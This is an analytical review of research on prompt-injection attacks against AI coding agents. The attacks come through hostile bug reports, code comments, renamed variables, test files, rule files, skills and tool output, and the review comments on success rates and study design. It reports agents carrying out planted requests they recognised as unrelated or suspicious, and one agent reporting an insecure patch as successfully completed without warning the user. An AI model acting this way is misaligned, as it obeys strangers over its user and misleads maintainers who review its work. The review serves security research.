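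A successful request for an insecure change can have a harmless result, as in one example that Peng and colleagues print in full. The Django issue was about the permissions of uploaded files, and the added suggestion was about displaying user data. The agent changed the permission setting, then looked for somewhere to carry out the suggestion. It chose a file from Django's own tests, which websites built with Django do not run, and after several failed edits it inserted code there that displays submitted data without making it safe.

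### The claim about the model's internal state

Peng and colleagues also argue that the attack works through the model's internal state, and that watching an agent's behaviour is therefore not enough to stop it. They base this on a second experiment with mini-SWE-agent, in which they recorded the agent's steps on an unaltered issue until just before it wrote the patch. They then added the bad suggestion to the issue, replayed the recorded steps as if the agent had just taken them, and let the model continue.

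The flaw still appeared about as often with the replayed steps as without them. For the logging suggestion, the success rate for Kimi K2 was 47.5% with the steps and 54.2% without them, while for Qwen3-Coder it was 25.0% with them and 19.0% without. The percentages imply samples of about 120 and 84 issues, so chance could explain both differences.

A language model keeps a numerical record of the text it has read, called the key-value cache, and uses it to generate each new word. Peng and colleagues conclude that the suggestion contaminates this record early on and affects the patch later. But the suggestion was still in the conversation when the model wrote the patch. Because the cache covers everything the model has read, saying that the attack acts through the cache means little more than that the model read the suggestion and used it. To test for hidden influence, researchers would have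 to remove the suggestion before the agent began to edit and see whether the flaw still appeared. Peng and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that they inferred the mechanism from behaviour and did not examine the model's internal representations.

The Django example comes from this experiment, and the influence is plain to anyone reading the agent's notes. After the replayed steps ended and the agent had made the real fix, it wrote that the extra request seemed unrelated to the issue but that it should still carry it out.

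The experiment does support the narrower point that an agent can read all the right files, with no sign of trouble, and still follow the bad suggestion at the end. A monitor that checked only the early steps would miss the attack, but the later steps and the patch contain evidence that a monitor could detect.

### Obedience or security failure

An agent that adds logging because a bug report asks for it has not obviously failed, since it was assigned the issue and its patch does what the issue says. Peng and colleagues note on their project page that a well-meaning developer could have copied the same advice from a tutorial. The agent would see identical text whether the report came from that developer or an attacker. The version of the paper published in 2026 focuses on the attacker and does not discuss the well-meaning developer.

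Some companies have taken a similar view of other attacks. *Takedown* (2025) reported security problems in coding agents to the companies that make them, and some replied that the behaviour was intended and that they would not change it, mainly because the user has to start the task that sets off the attack. Those problems mostly concerned harm to the user's machine, but the argument applies equally to a maintainer who assigns a hostile issue to an agent.

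The opposing view starts from the instruction hierarchy, which says that when instructions conflict, a model should put the developer's first, then the user's, then any in third-party material. According to *On Task, Off Track* (2026), third-party material may supply information and even guide the work, but it can't authorize a departure from what the user asked for. By that standard, the agent in the Django example failed. The user wanted a bug fixed, and the agent noticed that the extra request had nothing to do with the bug.

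The rule is hard to apply to bug reports because they are full of legitimate instructions. A good report explains how to reproduce the problem and what the software should do instead, and an agent that ignored all of this could not fix anything. *AlignSentinel* (2026) separates instructions that fit the user's task from those meant to override it, and finds that existing detectors often treat both as malicious. A repair agent has to act on what strangers write, but an agent with a narrower job can follow the rule more easily. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) quotes the rules for an agent in one of Microsoft's Azure projects. The agent must treat issue text as untrusted, never carry out arbitrary instructions from it, and do nothing except generate one kind of software package and report on progress.

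The scaffold explains much of the result for mini-SWE-agent. Its standard prompt presents the issue text as the task description and instructs the agent to make the changes it requires. The prompt does not distinguish the bug from the extra suggestion. An agent that takes this literally will treat a stranger's advice as part of the user's request, and would be right to do so under the instruction hierarchy. Much of the fault then lies with the people who connect such a scaffold to a public issue page.

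A request to undo a security fix is a harder case because the harmful change is the whole task, so the agent can't separate it from a legitimate one. The request may even be reasonable, since security fixes sometimes break legitimate uses, and a maintainer may withdraw one until a better version is ready. The request is suspicious because it comes from a stranger and weakens a protection.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden text on GitHub, recommends that an agent check who wrote a marker and act only on markers from the project's own bots and trusted accounts. If the same rule applied to repair, anyone could report a broken page, but only a maintainer could ask for a change to security code. The rule would not help against a trusted colleague who pastes in bad advice.

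Agents refuse some requests, so obedience doesn't fully explain why they make insecure changes. In *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), some agents refused when the prompt openly asked for a vulnerability, and a few named the flaw they were declining to write. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never wrote three of the four flaws that Peng and colleagues requested. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause either. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested could usually name the flaw in their own code when asked to review it, and in *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026) Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected most proposed changes that would have undone a security fix. Since these agents already judge whether some requests are safe, it is fair to count it as a failure when they miss a dangerous one that sounds helpful.

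The strongest complaint against the agent is that it didn't warn the user. A competent human programmer might well carry out an odd request to log private data or remove a security check, but would mention the risk first. In the Django example, the agent's closing message listed both changes as successfully completed and didn't mention the risk. Neither study measured how often agents warned the user, although a warning would give a maintainer the chance to reject the patch.

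Neither study gave an agent the same request from both a maintainer and a stranger. If the agent complied equally often with both, the problem would be that it ignores who is asking, and training models to spot deception would do little to solve it. The scaffold would have to label each piece of text with who wrote it and which changes that person may request. Peng and colleagues tried a general reminder to write secure code, which lowered the success rate of the logging suggestion but left it well above the clean rate.

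## Bug reports rewritten by software to mislead repair agents

Peng and colleagues added the same advice to every bug report. An attacker can instead use software to rewrite each genuine report, adding false details that make an insecure change look like part of the repair. Two research groups have tried this, and in both studies most of the patches that passed the tests contained the flaw the attacker intended.

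The flaws included some that agents had mostly refused to add before. Peng and colleagues' suggestion to run outside text as code succeeded on only about 3% of issues. But when software rewrote the bug reports, agents often added code that could run an attacker's commands.

### Reachable flaws in correct patches

Chen, He and colleagues (2025) introduced the first of these attacks, SWExploit, in *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents*, which has also appeared as *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*. They rewrote the reports for the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite and gave them to SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent and ExpeRepair, a repair agent that draws on a memory of earlier repairs. The agents ran on three versions of Claude Sonnet and two of Google's Gemini. In the main test, the intended flaw was operating-system command injection (CWE-78).

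The table shows the results, in percent, for the 12 combinations the researchers tested. A reachable flaw is one that Bandit flagged in a function that other code calls, and a triggered flaw is one the researchers set off with prepared inputs. The last two columns are these shares multiplied by the fix rate for rewritten reports, which gives the percentage of all attempts that produced a fix with such a flaw.

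| Agent and model | Bugs fixed, original reports | Bugs fixed, rewritten reports | Correct patches with a reachable flaw | Correct patches with a triggered flaw | Correct with a reachable flaw, of all attempts | Correct with a triggered flaw, of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 17 | 75 | 33 | 13 | 6 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42 | 41 | 80 | 10 | 33 | 4 |
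| mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 48 | 48 | 78 | 53 | 37 | 25 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 30 | 74 | 46 | 22 | 14 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 | 11 | 91 | 73 | 10 | 8 |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 16 | 82 | 37 | 13 | 6 |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41 | 32 | 82 | 39 | 26 | 12 |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 46 | 45 | 87 | 45 | 39 | 20 |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33 | 30 | 75 | 44 | 23 | 13 |
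| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 10 | 84 | 42 | 8 | 4 |
| ExpeRepair, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41 | 38 | 71 | 31 | 27 | 12 |
| ExpeRepair, Claude Sonnet 4 | 53 | 48 | 75 | 42 | 36 | 20 |

Between 71% and 91% of correct patches had a reachable flaw. The 91% represents only about 30 of 33 patches.

The attack usually did little to stop agents from fixing the real bug. In eight of the 12 combinations, the fix rate fell by five percentage points or less, and the largest drop was ten points. The rewritten reports stayed close in meaning to the originals, scoring above 0.93 on a similarity measure where identical texts score 1.

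The attacking software could make up to ten attempts at each report and test each one against the agent it was meant to mislead, which a stranger posting on a public issue page normally could not do. When the researchers allowed only one attempt, the share of correct patches with a reachable flaw fell from 80% to 63% for mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A single attempt would therefore still have worked on most of the bugs that this agent and model could fix.

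The share also depended on which model rewrote the reports, ranging from 39% to 94% for the same pair across four models. The rates in the table therefore partly reflect the attacker's tools, which have improved since 2025.

Chen and colleagues didn't report how often the same check found a flaw in patches for the original reports, but the earlier attacks they adapted for comparison give a rough upper limit. Those attacks left a reachable flaw in at most 8% of correct patches with Claude models and at most 20% with Gemini models. Unaltered reports presumably would have led to the flaw less often than these attacks did, so the rate without an attacker was probably close to zero.

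### Why many of the flaws could not be triggered

The researchers triggered the flaw in 10% to 73% of correct patches. In every combination, this was well below the share with a reachable flaw. One reason is that a flaw counts as reachable if other code calls the function containing it, which is a weak condition. For example, an agent might write a function that runs commands, but the only code that calls it always passes a fixed value. Bandit would flag the function and the call would count, but no outsider could misuse it.

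A trigger may also fail because the agent built a working flaw in a form that the prepared inputs don't fit. The researchers therefore call the trigger rate a lower bound, since it counts only flaws shown to work.

About four in five of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct patches had a reachable flaw, whether the model ran in mini-SWE-agent or SWE-agent. But the researchers triggered the flaw in only 10% of correct patches from mini-SWE-agent, compared with 39% from SWE-agent. Each percentage is based on roughly 100 correct patches, so chance can't explain the difference. Either the flaws from mini-SWE-agent more often failed to work, or the researchers' prepared inputs were less suited to triggering them. The researchers don't report how many of the failures had each cause.

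Reading the patches could have settled this, but Chen and colleagues say the patches are so long that checking them manually is extremely difficult. The average patch had 764 lines and the longest had 19,702, compared with about 33 lines for the developers' own fixes in SWE-bench. A few very long patches probably raise the average considerably.

The trigger rate is a lower bound on how many of the flaws work when someone runs the affected code with the right input, not on how many projects an outsider could break into. SWE-bench projects are mostly libraries that other programmers build into their own applications, and whether an outsider's input reaches a given function depends on the application. Chen and colleagues did not study how an attacker would exploit a finished product.

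Between 4% and 25% of all attempts produced a patch that fixed the bug, passed the tests and contained a flaw that the researchers triggered. Even 4% would be a serious problem for a project that merged such patches automatically.

### One set of reports for several models

In a September 2026 study, Trad and colleagues gave their attacker less information. The attacker doesn't know which agent or model a project uses, so every model receives the same reports and gets one attempt at each. The researchers took 150 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified and prepared five hostile reports for each, one per type of flaw. They call the resulting 750 reports SWEADV.

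The study tested mini-SWE-agent with three models that were near the top of the SWE-bench rankings when the study began. A patch counted as a successful attack if it passed the tests and contained the flaw, and the flaw was connected to the repaired code. The last column is the attack success rate divided by the fix rate under attack.

| Model | Bugs fixed, original reports | Bugs fixed, hostile reports | Patches with the flaw | Attack success rate | Flawed share of correct patches |
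|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 55.3% | 63.5% | 81.7% | 52.5% | 83% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 54.0% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R | 67.3% | 64.1% | 76.3% | 48.5% | 76% |

Of the correct patches, 74% to 83% were flawed, which is close to what Chen and colleagues found. The attack success rates are higher than any in the SWExploit table mainly because these agents fixed more bugs. The two attacks may differ in strength, though, since Trad and colleagues got success rates of only 18.8% to 26.4% when they ran their rebuilt version of SWExploit on their own models.

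GPT-5 mini fixed more bugs with the hostile reports than with the originals. Trad and colleagues suggest that the rewriting added concrete repair guidance, which also helped the model fix the real bug. They had used the developers' fix while preparing each report, so a report might contain a hint about where the fault was, even though the model that wrote it never saw the fix. An attacker who reports an open bug has no fix to consult. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since the rate for the original reports comes from only 150 attempts.

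The attack's success rate varied with the type of flaw. It was highest for weak hashing, at 64.0% with MiniMax-M2.5, and lowest for path traversal, at 44.7% with the same model and 40.0% with DeepSeek-R. Path traversal in this study lets an attacker choose where a program writes a file. Each rate comes from 150 attempts, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the 19-point gap between the two flaws with MiniMax-M2.5 is too large for that.

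Trad and colleagues think weak hashing is easier to add because it fits in a small, self-contained piece of code. Code that writes files is more likely to clash with a project's tests or its assumptions about where files belong. Weak hashing is probably also the least dangerous of the five flaw types, because an attacker must obtain the hashes before their weakness is useful. Peng and colleagues' best result was for a similarly modest flaw. In Trad and colleagues' study, however, attacks succeeded in at least 40% of attempts for all five types, including command execution and the unsafe loading of stored data.

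These flaws may be harder to exploit than their names suggest, because they take the attacker's input from environment variables, the settings a program receives from the system it runs on. A website visitor can't normally change those settings, and anyone who can change them often has considerable access to the machine already. The researchers ran patches with controlled inputs to check that the flaws could work, but they didn't publish a separate exploit rate. The success rate is therefore good evidence that agents will add dangerous code at a stranger's request, but weaker evidence that the stranger could exploit it.

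### Reports that had already worked

SWEADV includes only bug reports that had already misled an agent once. Trad and colleagues gave each report to mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept it only if the resulting patch contained the flaw and connected it to the rest of the code. The patch didn't have to pass the tests. If a report failed, the software wrote another version and tried again. Trad and colleagues don't report how many versions this took.

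Selecting cases this way makes the rates of 48.5% to 54.0% too high for an attacker who posts reports untested, but they are reasonable estimates for one who first tests each report on a stand-in agent. A careful attacker could do that, since mini-SWE-agent and the target projects' code are public. However, the stand-in used the same scaffold as the agents in the final test, and a real attacker might guess the scaffold wrong.

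Trad and colleagues then tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. To save time and money, they used only the 206 reports that had fooled all three other models. Opus 4.5 fixed the bug in 98.1% of these cases and added the flaw in 86.4%. It did both in 176 cases (85.4%).

The 206 reports are evidently those for which all three models' patches contained malicious code and also passed the tests. The paper mentions only the first condition, but at least 249 reports must have met it, given injection rates of 81.7%, 75.2% and 76.3% on 750 reports. The second condition would explain why Opus 4.5 fixed nearly every bug, since three other models had already fixed the same ones.

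On these 206 reports, the attack success rate against each of the other three models was 100% by definition, although their rates on the full set were about half that. The 85.4% therefore can't be used to rank Opus 4.5 against them, and it is little help in predicting how the model would do on the other 544 reports. The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 on the full set could be anywhere from 23%, if it resisted all 544, to 96%, if all of them fooled it.

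This kind of selection raised attack success rates about fivefold for two models tested in a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models by planting text in material that an agent would read. About a third of the scenarios involved coding agents. Attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, the least vulnerable. When the researchers reran 2,679 attacks that had each worked against at least one model, the rates rose to 45% and 2.5%.

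### Whether better models are easier to mislead

Trad and colleagues suggest that better coding models might be easier to fool because they follow instructions better, including hostile ones. Peng and colleagues made a similar claim, but their results only partly supported it. An attack in SWEADV succeeds only if the model adds the flaw and writes a patch that passes the tests, and a model's ability may affect these differently.

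Better models do more harm through patches that fix the bug but contain a flaw, because more of their patches pass. In Chen and colleagues' results for SWE-agent, the flawed share of correct patches was similar for both models, at 82% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 87% with Claude Sonnet 4. But Claude Sonnet 4 fixed nearly three times as many bugs under attack, so the share of all attempts that ended in a correct patch with a flaw tripled, from 13% to 39%.

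Neither the SWEADV results nor those of Chen and colleagues suggest that better models are more likely to add the flaw. Among the three models in the main SWEADV test, MiniMax-M2.5 fixed the most bugs from the original reports and GPT-5 mini the fewest, yet GPT-5 mini added the flaw more often than MiniMax-M2.5. Chen and colleagues found a reachable flaw in 69% to 83% of all patches, correct or not, across pairs whose normal fix rates ranged from 11% to 53%. The ten attempts allowed for each report may have evened out some differences between models.

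The best support for the hypothesis comes from a different kind of test, prompt injection benchmarks. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) compared three of Meta's Llama models on several of these benchmarks, and the model that followed instructions best was the easiest to attack on every one. Training the models to resist such attacks then lowered the success rate for all three. Three models from one family are a small sample, and the comparison assumes that Meta trained them in similar ways. Still, better instruction following plausibly makes a model more vulnerable unless its developer counters the effect.

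The pattern does not hold across models from different companies. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, models with higher scores on a test of advanced science were slightly harder to attack, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Within the Claude family, the most capable model was the most resistant. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. This is only indirect evidence against the hypothesis, because a science test doesn't measure how well a model follows instructions.

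Selection can't account for the whole difference between Opus 4.5's two results. In the competition, it was the hardest model to mislead, and even attacks that had already worked on some model succeeded against it only 2.5% of the time. In SWEADV, the attacks' success rate against it on the full set would be at least 23%, even if it had resisted every report it never received.

A better explanation is that the attacks in the two tests were different. In the competition, the planted text tried to get the agent to do something its user clearly wouldn't want, and the agent also had to hide this in its final answer. In SWEADV, the hostile request resembled ordinary maintenance and was part of the bug report the agent had been told to resolve. A model can be good at ignoring instructions that obviously come from the wrong source and still be unable to tell that a requirement in its assigned task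 is malicious. Even a model judge used only to detect SWEADV's hostile reports was often wrong. If this explanation is right, Opus 4.5's inability to tell which instructions to trust was a bigger problem than any tendency to follow instructions too readily.

Tests of newer models use other attacks, and their results are mixed. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in mini-SWE-agent by planting instructions in files, terminal output and other material the agent would encounter. Most of these attacks targeted the machine or its data, so their success rates don't measure how often agents write insecure code. A model judge found that attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5, 12.6% with the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% with the much smaller GPT-5 nano. Fixed checks for concrete damage gave a higher rate for GPT-5.4, 19.6%, but ranked the three models in the same order.

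GPT-5 behaved much as the hypothesis predicts. It often treated planted instructions as necessary steps and carried them out alongside the user's task, which it completed in 94.3% of the attacked runs. GPT-5.4 performed the tasks equally well without an attack but was misled less often, so a model can evidently be harder to mislead without being worse at ordinary work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of being misled, 3.2%, but only because a cost limit cut many of its runs short.

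Nguyen and colleagues also found that success depends heavily on the scaffold. They took attacks that had worked in mini-SWE-agent and repeated them with the same model in Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents. Only 102 of 456 (22%) worked again. Some would have failed on a second try in mini-SWE-agent too, so the scaffold alone doesn't explain the drop. It is still a reason to be cautious about SWEADV's main results, which all come from mini-SWE-agent.

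*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) is the closest test of newer models on hostile bug reports. It tested three commercial agents (Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop) on malicious issues, using GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of these issues, 66.5% got past every safeguard. The GPT models accepted most kinds of request, while Sonnet 4.6 was more selective and blocked more of those that could do serious damage. Nearly all the refusals came from the models rather than the products around them. The 66.5% figure doesn't measure how many issues led to a flawed patch that passed its tests, so it can't be compared with the SWEADV rates. The results do show that models released at about the same time can differ widely in which requests they refuse.

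Ordinary instructions can also lead newer, capable models to write less secure code, even when nobody intends harm. Sun and colleagues compared the same agents with and without an instruction to follow a project's existing style, which is a cleaner test of obedience than comparing different models. The agents copied more insecure code when given the instruction, but this doesn't show that more capable agents are more easily led.

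## Poisoned code comments, repository files and tool output

Besides bug reports, attackers can use other material that a coding agent reads, such as source files and error messages. Some agents also read a list of the project's file names before anyone opens a file, so *Takedown* counts file names among the places where an attacker can put text.

Success rates for attacks through poisoned code comments, repository files and tool output range from almost zero to 100%. Much of that range comes from studies counting different outcomes as success, such as insecure code, a dangerous package or stolen data. Several studies also don't give a rate for the same tasks without an attack.

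### Harmless edits to shared code

*XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can commit changes to a project the victim also works on. The attacker makes only edits that leave the program's behaviour the same, such as renaming a variable. The edited code is not insecure and contains no instructions. But coding assistants automatically add nearby code to their prompts, and the new name may change what the model writes. None of the seven major assistants the researchers examined let developers see, limit or log the code it gathered.

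The researchers tested eight models on Python tasks from CWEval. Each prompt included three solved problems as the surrounding code, and software searched for renamings that changed the model's answer. An attack counted as successful if the new answer passed every functional test but failed at least one security test. The average success rate was 52.3%. It was 50% for GPT-4.1, 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about a quarter for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, the most resistant model. The paper's headline figure of 73.2% also includes tests in which the attack only had to cause an ordinary bug.

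The clean rate is zero by design, because the researchers attacked only tasks the model had already answered correctly. The models had answered 36% to 52% of the tasks correctly, and CWEval is small, so each model's rate probably comes from around ten tasks.

The search also makes the rates hard to apply elsewhere. It averaged between about 2,900 and 5,900 queries per task, so a model that wrote the flaw after only one renaming in a thousand would probably fail the test. The 52.3% therefore estimates how often a determined attacker can find a renaming that causes a flaw, and an arbitrary renaming would cause one much less often. The attacker also has to reproduce the victim's assistant, model and surrounding code closely enough for the search to be useful. Štorek and colleagues consider this feasible because companies tend to standardize on a few tools.

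They also tried the attack on GitHub Copilot in a Django application. Copilot initially wrote a safe database query, but after they renamed one variable, it wrote one that allowed SQL injection. The result held across several sessions, and GitHub has since fixed the problem. This single chosen example shows that the effect can occur in a commercial product, but not how often it would.

An insider with commit rights could add a vulnerability directly, but the indirect route is less conspicuous because a reviewer sees only a harmless renaming, and the flaw appears later in a colleague's work. In the three cases that Štorek and colleagues examined closely, the model left out a check or a cleaning step that it otherwise included, so nothing in the code looked suspicious.

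Attackers can also plant insecure examples, as Sun and colleagues pointed out. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) cites earlier research that added vulnerable code to the reference material a model retrieves while programming, and another study that stored insecure coding preferences in the long-term memory of chat assistants.

### Comments that ask for insecure code

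An attacker can state what they want in plain words in a code comment. The comment might reach a project through a contribution, a copied snippet or a dependency. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, tested ten open models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters. The models completed code in a single step, without an agent's tools or repeated attempts.

Each model completed 700 small web functions in which a comment described an insecure way to do the job, and 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless comments. An answer counted as vulnerable if any of five detection tools found a weakness of at least medium severity. Depending on the model, 77.4% to 92.3% of the answers were vulnerable with the insecure comments, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on the ordinary tasks. For Granite-3B-Code-Instruct, a small model from IBM, the rates were 86.7% and 3.7%.

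The difference between those two rates reflects the choice of tasks as well as the comment. All the attack tasks involved a visitor's input reaching a sensitive operation, while most of the ordinary tasks offered little opportunity for a vulnerability. On benchmarks built around a known flaw, models often write insecure code without any attacker. If these ten models would have written insecure code in half of the web tasks without the comment, the comment would have added about 37 percentage points for the Granite model instead of 83. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this and say that isolating the comment's effect would require matched tasks that differ only in the comment.

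The detection tools add some uncertainty too. One searched for patterns that might overlap with the insecure code requested in the comments. Without that tool, the attack rate was about 62% to 79% for eight of the models and 46% to 54% for the other two. The tools also counted any weakness, even if it wasn't the one requested.

The test also gave the models little reason to distrust the comments. The prompt told each model to complete the parts of the code that the comments marked, so the insecure comment was effectively the user's request. The results show that small models will write insecure code when a comment describes it, but not how often an agent doing a different task would act on a comment it happened to read.

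The study included three pairs of models in which only one model had been trained to follow instructions. In each pair, the model without this training wrote vulnerable code slightly more often, by 2.7 to 8.1 percentage points. A model that only continues text will also continue a comment, so training to follow instructions can't fully explain why models are misled.

### Test and build files

Agents run files as well as read them. In *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker alters a test or configuration file so that running it sends private data from the user's machine to a server. This harms the machine but adds no flaw to the agent's code, so the success rates can't be compared with rates of insecure code. The study also measured how much the user's request affects the risk.

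In 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded 45.5% of the time when the user asked the agent to run the tests, 14.8% when the user asked for a new feature and 8.6% when the user asked for a bug fix. It succeeded 20.5% of the time with very short, vague requests and 25.8% with the standard wording. In one case that Zhu and colleagues examined, the agent given the short request was no more suspicious than the agent given the standard wording, but it ran fewer tests and never reached the poisoned one.

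The rate also differed widely between products. Without any added instruction files, it was 22.6% for Codex and 7.7% for OpenCode, both with GPT-5.4, and 6.6% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Part of the gap may come from agents doing less work, since an agent that stops early may never run the poisoned file. One table in the paper lists task completion rates of 36.8% for Codex and 20.6% for OpenCode in these runs. It lists zero for Claude Code in 610 runs, which suggests a fault in the runs or the scoring.

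### Instruction files

Many projects now contain a file written for agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that describes the project's structure, commands and coding rules. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) explains that an agent loads this file when a session starts and keeps it in the prompt throughout. People also download ready-made versions from public collections, so an agent may treat a stranger's text as project policy.

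In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added text to rule files telling the agent to use an attacker's package instead of a well-known one. They counted an attack as successful if the finished code imported the attacker's package. They included only tasks for which the agent chose the right package without the attack, so the rate without an attack is zero by design.

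Across five models in OpenHands, the attack succeeded in an average of 79.3% of cases, or 67.7% when success also required the code to run and call the attacker's package. Software had refined the attack text against a stand-in agent, which in these main tests matched the agent under attack. A simple handwritten version succeeded in 15.0% of cases.

The researchers then tested text refined on OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder-30B against other agents and models. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the finished code imported the attacker's package, with one column for each genuine package it replaced.

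| Agent and model | pandas | Matplotlib | seaborn | SciPy | NumPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 81.1 | 66.0 | 38.6 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.3-Codex | 90.5 | 98.0 | 93.2 | 61.8 | 19.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.9 | 93.9 | 82.5 | 77.5 | 75.3 |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 95.7 | 92.0 | 87.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.2 | 37.7 | 31.0 |

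NumPy is the most widely used of the five packages and, for most of these agents, the hardest to replace. Wang and colleagues suggest that popular packages appear so often in training data that models are less likely to accept a substitute.

Claude Code's lower rates were partly due to luck. The researchers read its record for all 87 NumPy tasks and found that the attack had succeeded in 27. In another 33, the agent first imported the attacker's package but went back to NumPy when the import failed, because nobody had installed the package yet. So it had followed the false instruction at some point in at least 60 of the 87 tasks (69%). In 16 tasks, it recognized the text as suspicious and refused. In three of the successful attacks, it recognized the attack but complied anyway.

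Most of these tasks involved writing a new file. On 43 tasks that required changes across an existing project, which is closer to repair work, the success rate was only 18.6%, or about eight tasks. The researchers think the instruction has less influence when the prompt contains a lot of other code. Another likely reason is that the project already imports the genuine package, so the agent doesn't have to choose one.

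This study offers some evidence that better models are easier to mislead. Among models run with the OpenHands scaffold, those that completed more ordinary tasks also tended to adopt the attacker's package more often. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, did so in 23% to 50% of cases, depending on the package. No such relationship appeared across different scaffolds running the same model.

Instruction files that encourage insecure code have had much less effect. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller wrote moderate and forceful versions of instruction files for 12 types of flaw. The files presented leaving out defensive checks as good engineering practice. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 27B and with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 36 tasks in real C and C++ projects, both with and without the files. They counted a solution as secure if an input known to trigger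 the original flaw no longer triggered it.

The share of secure solutions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were improvements. In 30 of 204 pairs of attempts at the same task, only one of the two solutions was secure, and in 15 of those 30 it came from the run with the file. A moderate effect on any one agent could have gone undetected, because each agent tried each task only once per condition. Across all the pairs, though, an average loss of ten points or more looks unlikely.

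The file did influence some solutions. In one, Claude Code told the user that it had followed the project's instructions to leave out extra checks, and warned that malformed input could still cause a fault. That solution was insecure, while the one written without the file was secure.

The two studies measured very different things. One tested whether an agent would choose a named package, a single decision that directly shows whether it followed the instruction. The other tested an instruction to leave out checks, which has to affect the one check that matters. The model may include that check by default despite the instruction, or omit it even without the instruction. Wang and colleagues also refined their text by testing it on an agent, while Santos de Moura and colleagues only revised theirs by hand. The 79% rate for package substitution is therefore not representative of instruction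 files in general.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) also found low rates in a small test of an author's own rules file. No agent accepted a planted package in 30 runs with that file or without a rules file. With a neutral file instead, agents crossed one of the test's boundaries in 4 of 60 runs. The test is too small to rank agents, but it shows that planted text often has no effect.

### Skills and invented package names

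A skill is a reusable set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a user's request matches its description. *MalSkillBench* (2026) compares skills to the third-party packages that programmers install, and reports that the security company Snyk found 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills in one marketplace. A larger survey, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), confirmed malicious behaviour in 157 of 98,380 skills from two registries, about one in 630. The registries removed all 157. These counts include skills that steal passwords and keys, so they don't show how many lead agents to write insecure code.

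Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Me, Import This*, altered skills to steer models towards an attacker's package. They counted how often the package's name appeared in imports, installation commands or dependency lists in response to ordinary requests. With the altered skills, the name appeared substantially more often for several open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder. They counted the name whether or not anyone installed the package, and a package named in a suggested command may never be added to the project.

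Attackers can also exploit package names that a model invents on its own, which is usually called package hallucination. An attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can publish malicious packages under those names and wait for a model to import one. The attacker needs no access to the project or to anything the agent reads. Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both call their own attacks a form of package hallucination, but in their experiments the model takes the name from text that an attacker wrote. A model that never invented a name could still obey a malicious skill, so preventing invented names is not enough.

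### Output from tools and services

An agent has to read the results of the programs it runs, and another team or company may control part of what it runs. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker control of a service that the agent needed for its task. When the agent's test of the service failed, the error message contained false repair advice. The attacker couldn't change the agent, the user's request or the files on the user's side.

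Only one of the study's ten attacks targeted what goes into the project, through a request to add an untrusted package. The others exposed information, changed settings or records on the victim's side, or wasted computing power. The package attack succeeded in all 300 runs with mini-SWE-agent, which covered five models and four programming languages. It also succeeded in 14 of 15 runs with Codex and GPT-5.4-mini, and in all 15 with Claude Code and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

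Fu and colleagues did not report a clean rate for this outcome. It should be near zero, because they created the package for the experiment and the agent had no other reason to use it. A run counted as a success if the agent either installed the package or added it to the project's configuration. Installing a package on one machine does not put it in the software that other people receive, so the agent may have added it to the project less often than the success rate suggests. All the runs also used versions of one small to-do application, and the 15 runs in each setting repeated the same attack. The results show that the attack works reliably in that situation, but not how often it would work in others.

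For three of the other attacks, the researchers put the same text in three places and told the agent to look there. The table gives success rates over 45 runs for each model and location.

| Where the agent read the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Project document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
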